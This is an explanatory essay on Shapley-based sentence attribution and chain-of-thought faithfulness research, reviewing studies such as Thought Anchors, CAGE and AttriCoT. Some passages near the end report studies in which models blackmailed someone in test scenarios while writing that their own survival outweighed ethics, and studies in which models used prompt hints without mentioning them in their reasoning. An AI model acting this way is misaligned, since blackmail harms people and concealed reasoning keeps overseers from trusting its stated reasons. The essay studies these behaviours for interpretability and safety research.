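Qwen3's rating fell the most when the sentences on its own list were deleted. Measured in standard deviations of each model's ratings, however, deleting SHAP's sentences had the largest effect, lowering BERT large's rating by 0.8, compared with 0.34 for Qwen3's list and 0.04 for Mistral Small's.

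Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the large models' lists, but their evidence doesn't fully support this because each method explained a different kind of model. The prompt for the lists also described the rating as an expert's, although a model had predicted it, and asked which sentences had influenced the rating. A language model could reasonably answer with sentences that showed good or bad teaching rather than those that had determined its own rating.

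They also tested each type of model with the other's ranking. Deleting sentences from the large models' lists changed the encoders' ratings much less than deleting SHAP's sentences did, as expected, because SHAP had scored those encoders and the large models had not. More surprisingly, deleting the top SHAP sentence often changed a large model's rating considerably, although further deletions had little effect. On average, the SHAP rankings and the large models' lists shared only one or two of their ten sentences.

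The measure also averages the changes with their signs, so a sentence that raised the rating can cancel out one that lowered it. The average could therefore be close to zero for both influential sentences and randomly chosen ones, even if every deletion changed the rating.

The encoders had also learned little about the ratings. The best encoder's average error was 0.96 points, the same as always guessing the median. Its SHAP scores may correctly identify the sentences that influenced its predictions, but they are poor evidence of which sentences make feedback good.

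### What a sentence score supports

When whole sentences are the players, a sentence's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders of adding the sentences. For example, adding the sentence might raise the log-probability of the answer by 0.4 on average. That value applies only to one model, one removal rule and one way of dividing the text. Summing the sentence's token scores gives only the tokens' total share of the effect when the program adds each token separately.

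As with single tokens, neither score predicts how deleting the sentence will change the output. In the parcel email, deleting either sentence lowers the output from 1 to 0, although the sentences score 1/2 each when treated as players, or 2/3 and 1/3 when their token scores are summed.

Sentence scores also depend on where sentences end. If the customer writes "Parcel? Lost. Refund?", each of the three sentences scores 1/3, although the filter treats both emails the same.

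Adding up sentence scores for a group of sentences brings back the original problem. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) gives an example that applies equally well to sentences. Suppose sentences 1 and 2 add 1 to an output only when both are present, and sentences 3 and 4 add another 1 in the same way. Each sentence gets a score of ½. The scores of sentences 1 and 2 add up to 1, as do those of sentences 1 and 3, and merging either pair into one player also gives a score of 1. But deleting sentences 1 and 2 lowers the output by 1, while deleting sentences 1 and 3 lowers it by 2.

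Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, removes the members of a group one at a time and adds up the score each has just before its removal. Sentence 1 has a score of ½. Once it is removed, sentence 2 has a score of 0, but sentence 3 still has a score of ½. The pair 1 and 2 therefore gets ½ and the pair 1 and 3 gets 1, which ranks the pairs correctly.

A high sentence score also doesn't show that the model used what the sentence states. "The trial was not successful" might raise the probability of an answer only because it contains the word "trial". To check this, a user can replace the sentence with a paraphrase and then with "The trial was successful". If the answer changes only when the meaning is reversed, the model probably used the meaning. If the answer stays the same in both cases but changes when the sentence is deleted, it may depend only on the topic or a single word.

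## Do the scores show how a model reasoned?

Replacing a sentence with a paraphrase or with its opposite can show whether a model used its meaning. Readers of heat maps often go further and describe how the model reasoned. Such descriptions can contain three different claims:

- Dependence: the answer depends on this sentence.
- Influence: this sentence affected a later sentence that the model wrote.
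- Inference: the model drew the inference that this sentence states.

SHAP scores are evidence of which parts of a prompt a model's answer depends on, but they can't establish that the model made an inference, because models that work in different ways can get identical scores. Suppose a prompt says "Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl. Who is tallest?" One model compares the heights. Another picks the name that never follows the word "than". The table shows their answers when a program keeps the question and removes one or both statements.

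| Statements kept | Model that compares heights | Model that avoids names after "than" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No answer | No answer |
| First only | Anna | Anna |
| Second only | Ben | Ben |
| Both | Anna | Anna |

If the answer "Anna" scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, the first statement gets a Shapley value of 1 and the second gets 0 in both models. No formula applied to these four outputs could tell the models apart, but rewording the prompt can. Given "Ben is shorter than Anna. Carl is shorter than Ben", the first model still answers "Anna" but the second answers "Carl".

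The score of 0 is also misleading. Inferring that Anna is taller than Carl requires the second statement, and the first model does use it. The statement gets no credit because the model would have answered "Anna" without it.

### "Flawed reasoning" in a spam filter

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models to label emails "SPAM" or "LEGIT". The best was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on three collections of emails. To find out why it sometimes failed, they plotted SHAP scores for its mistakes, using the partition method, and inspected the plots by hand.

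In one case, the model labelled a computer security newsletter "LEGIT" when the expected label was "SPAM". In the plot, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed strongly towards "LEGIT", while "FREE" and "SPONSOR" pushed weakly towards "SPAM". Bobe and colleagues call this the model's flawed reasoning. They conclude that the model treats a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy, and that this rule directly causes its main type of error.

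The plot supports a narrower claim, that those words made "LEGIT" more likely in that email under that removal rule. "Security" and "Industry News" reflect the newsletter's topic as much as its style. A model that had only learned which words are common in legitimate emails could produce the same plot, as well as the plots for other emails, where "MONEY" and "transaction" pushed towards "SPAM". The model tested wrote only a one-word label, so it gave no written reasoning to compare with the diagnosis.

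Other details weaken the diagnosis. Bobe and colleagues trace the rule to the formal style of the Enron emails, a collection from the early 2000s, but they had also trained this model on two other collections. They also report that the Enron collection is full of jokes and chain letters. When they used the model to check the labels, its confident predictions contradicted 18% of them, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

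To test the style rule, a researcher would have to change only the style. For example, they could write several hundred scam emails in both a formal and an informal version, keeping the offer, links and telltale words the same, and compare the probability of "LEGIT". If the formal versions score higher even without words like "Security", the model probably responds to style. If the score changes only when "Security" is added or removed, the model is responding to that word rather than to style.

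Bobe and colleagues made pairs of emails that differed in one feature, such as a generic greeting or a suspicious link. They used the pairs to study attention heads and reported how the attention changed, but not how the label changed. In one head, the word "here" attended to the start of a numerical web address. They call this evidence of a direct causal link between the head and the feature, but an attention map can't show that without an intervention on the head.

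### When the model reads its own text

A model that writes a chain of thought also takes its own text as input, so a prompt word might affect the answer only through that text. Suppose a prompt says that tickets cost $14 and that Anna buys three. The model writes "The total is $42" and then answers "42". If a program removes the price but leaves the model's sentence in place, the answer will hardly change, because the model can copy 42 from that sentence. The price therefore has a small direct effect. Its total effect is large, because the model will probably give a different answer if it has to write everything again without the price.

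*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it. A SHAP score for the price measures the direct effect if the value function keeps the chain of thought fixed, and the total effect if the chain of thought can change.

Removing a step from the chain of thought involves the same choice. If the later text is held fixed, a step can seem unimportant because a later sentence repeats it. If the model rewrites the later text, it may write the step again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the step's content no longer reappears. The number of attempts this takes measures how strongly the model tends to return to the idea.

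Having the model write a new chain of thought for every coalition takes a lot of compute. Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning steps as the players instead. Gao (2023) had already proposed Shapley values for this purpose in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, and a reader objected that they let coalitions form in any order, although order matters in language. Keeping each step in its original position, as permutation sampling does with tokens, avoids part of this problem. But many coalitions will still contain a step without the earlier steps it builds on, and the model would rarely write such text.

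### Thought Anchors

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of sentences in a model's chains of thought in three ways. The model had 14 billion parameters and was trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

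Their first method is resampling. For each sentence $S_i$, the model continues 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, the model writes a replacement sentence $T_i$, and the program keeps only the continuations in which $T_i$ has a different meaning from $S_i$. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

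$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here *A* is the final answer with the sentence, and *A*′ is the answer with a replacement. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are the same and increases as they become more different.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, fell steadily until sentence 13. There it proposed converting the number to decimal, and its chance then rose sharply. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, missed this change because the model had not yet done the calculation.

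Resampling can also measure how much one sentence influences another. In a problem about page numbers, a sentence containing a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

The second method uses attention. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's weights over all pairs of tokens between two sentences, then looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Switching off the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads, lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37%. So receiver heads matter somewhat more than others, but removing about a quarter of the heads lowers accuracy sharply in both cases.

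The third method keeps the text fixed, blocks all attention to one sentence, and measures how the probabilities of later tokens change. This comes closer than resampling to measuring the direct effect of one sentence on another, because resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

Sentences that make a plan or express doubt scored high on both resampling and attention, and calculations scored low on both. Self-checks received a lot of attention but, according to resampling, had little effect on the final answer. The table compares how the methods ranked the effects of sentences on later sentences.

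| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Blocked attention and resampling | 0.20 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |
| Attention and blocked attention | 0.19 |

The agreement is consistent but weak. The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 texts and the second in 19, but with a correlation of 0.2, one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Some disagreement is normal because direct and total effects differ and resampling is noisy. The disagreement is smaller for nearby sentences, which have fewer sentences between them. Still, a sentence that stands out on one method may not stand out on another.

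Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention gives the model unfamiliar inputs and that a sentence's position affects how much attention it receives. They also note that their analysis doesn't fully handle conclusions the model could reach in several ways.

### Following influence through a graph

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents CAGE, a method for tracing an answer back to the prompt through the text in between. CAGE starts with scores from any attribution method, averaged over pairs of sentences as described earlier. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.

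In the ticket example, suppose 0.8 of the influence on the answer comes from "The total is $42" and 0.1 comes directly from each of the two prompt sentences, which give the price and the number of tickets. Suppose also that 0.6 of the influence on "The total is $42" comes from the price and 0.4 from the number of tickets. The price then gets a score of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the number of tickets gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. Scores based only on direct influence would give each 0.1.

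For longer texts, let $A_{ij}$ be the share of sentence *i*'s influence that comes from sentence *j*. The total influence over all routes is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

This is similar to attention rollout, except that the routes run through sentences instead of layers.

The paper tested CAGE with five underlying methods, none of them SHAP, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used mathematics problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. It measured the proportion of real sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total. When the underlying method removed whole sentences, CAGE raised this proportion from 0.26 to 0.44 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.23 to 0.43 for Qwen 3 8B. Across all methods and models, CAGE improved 17 of 20 results. It also beat direct influence in all 120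 deletion tests.

The deletion tests are the better evidence, because the first measure assumes that a model relies on every real sentence about equally. They show that following influence through the text helps find the prompt sentences an output depends on. The routes CAGE traces are less certain. If the model writes "Anna pays $42", it may take the name from one prompt sentence and the amount from another. CAGE passes credit for the answer "42" back to both, although the answer needs only the amount. Rescaling also hides weak dependence, because even a sentence that hardly depends on anything before it gets influences that add up to 1. Setting negative scores to zero removes any step that counted against the answer.

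In one example, a model had to list three facts from its prompt. CAGE's explanation of the second and third items also gave credit to the prompt sentence that the model had used for the first. The paper interprets this as the model keeping track of used facts to avoid repeating them. The scores are evidence that the first item influenced the later ones, but the paper's interpretation is a further claim about how the model reasoned. A simple test would be to delete the first item from the list and see whether the model then repeats that fact. The paper presents CAGE as an abstraction rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

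### AttriCoT

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish three levels at which one step can cause another: the model's internal mechanisms, the range of texts it might have written, and one fixed text. Their method, AttriCoT, works only on the last. It splits the prompt into units $x_s$ and the model's text into units $y_t$, removes units, and records the average log-probability per token, $L_t$, of each later unit. It then fits a linear model:

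$$L_t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if absent. Each coefficient α or β estimates how much an earlier unit raises the log-probability of unit *t*. One run of the model gives the log-probabilities of all later units, so 20 prompt units and 100 written units need only about 120 runs.

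By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time. Without the optional penalty on large coefficients, the linear model fits the resulting data exactly, so each coefficient is a leave-one-out score. Such a score can miss a step that the text repeats. A second version also removes random pairs of units, but its linear model still has no term for interactions between units.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five sets of questions. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much the log-probability of the unit they were explaining fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Higher is better within a row. The middle column shows results for an adapted version of the blocking method from Thought Anchors. The last column shows results for GPT-OSS-120B,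 a much larger language model that read the text and ranked the units by importance after seeing an example.

| Model | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors | GPT-OSS-120B's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 231 | 196 | 136 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 217 | 182 | 143 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3 8B | 139 | 123 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 167 | 161 | 72 |

AttriCoT also did best on nearly all the other combinations of model and dataset, though its lead was often small on logic puzzles. The test favours AttriCoT because its scores use the same kind of removal and the same log-probabilities as the test, whereas the Thought Anchors method measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens. Adding the pairs raised the first figure only from 231.0 to 232.4. The large gap to GPT-OSS-120B suggests that reading a chain of thought is a poor way to find the steps that later text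 depends on.

Wei and colleagues also found that the prompt's influence was high at the start of a chain of thought, fell, and rose again in the middle or later part. They suggest that the models were checking an answer against the question. They plan to test this interpretation, which the scores alone can't confirm.

### Does the answer follow the written reasoning?

A model can write a sensible chain of thought and still reach its answer some other way. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by inserting an error into one step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

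These figures suggest that models rely more on their written steps when a task is hard for them. The type of error probably matters too, although Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation to difficulty. In BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, but misleading statements did so in at most about 24%.

Tests that use planted errors may also underestimate how much the model's own text affects what it does. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, and inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

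Evidence from inside the models also suggests that task difficulty matters. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activations. On easy MMLU questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it, so much of the later text was not needed to reach it. On harder science questions, the researchers found signs of genuine reasoning. The models backtracked almost exclusively in responses where the probes detected large shifts towards or away from an answer.

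A hint in the prompt can reduce how much a model's written reasoning steps affect its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, gave a small Qwen3 model 100 moral dilemmas and used 50 continuations from each step to measure how the step changed the probability of the final answer. At least one step reliably changed this probability by more than 0.1 in 58% of responses without a hint, but in only 15% of responses with one, when the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

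Even so, a step with no measurable effect may be part of the reasoning. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a model always evaluates correctly. A step that works out one part of the expression is necessary, but it doesn't change the probability of the right answer because the model would have got that part right anyway. The step therefore scores zero, for the same reason that "Ben is taller than Carl" does.

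You can't reliably tell a step's effect from its wording. In one geometry problem, Du and colleagues found two similar sentences in which the model wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first had no effect, while the second raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

### Why a faithful step score is not enough

A step's score measures how its text affected the model's later output, not whether the model reached the step by the inference it states. For example, "3 × 14 = 42" may have a high score because the model copied "42" into its answer. The score would be just as high if the model had recalled 42 from a similar problem in its training data and written out the multiplication without using it.

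A chain of thought can also leave out a cause of the answer even when every step in it affects the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

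The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no single sentence causing most of the change. The hint had biased many small decisions. For instance, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A faithful attribution method would give many of the copied sentences positive scores, but someone who read only the highlighted sentences would not learn about the hint. Scoring the prompt as well could reveal it, provided the model generates its reasoning again when the hint is removed.

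Such omissions are common. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models used hints but mentioned them less than 20% of the time. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

A stated reason can also have almost no effect on a model's decision. In the blackmail scenarios, models sometimes wrote that their own survival took priority over ethics. When Macar and colleagues resampled until such statements no longer appeared, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The statements about survival were also the easiest to remove. Their low score counts against the reading that self-preservation drove the decision,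 but it doesn't rule out a motive that the model never wrote down.

*Position* (2026) describes a more direct test of a stated reason, in which the tester changes the factors given as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If the stated reason for rejecting a loan application is a missed payment, the tester can remove the missed payment and keep everything else the same. If the model still rejects the application, that payment was not decisive. If the model approves it, the stated reason has passed one test. Further tests should vary the wording and the other facts, because the model that avoids names after "than" would pass every test that used "taller than" and fail only when the wording changed to "shorter than".
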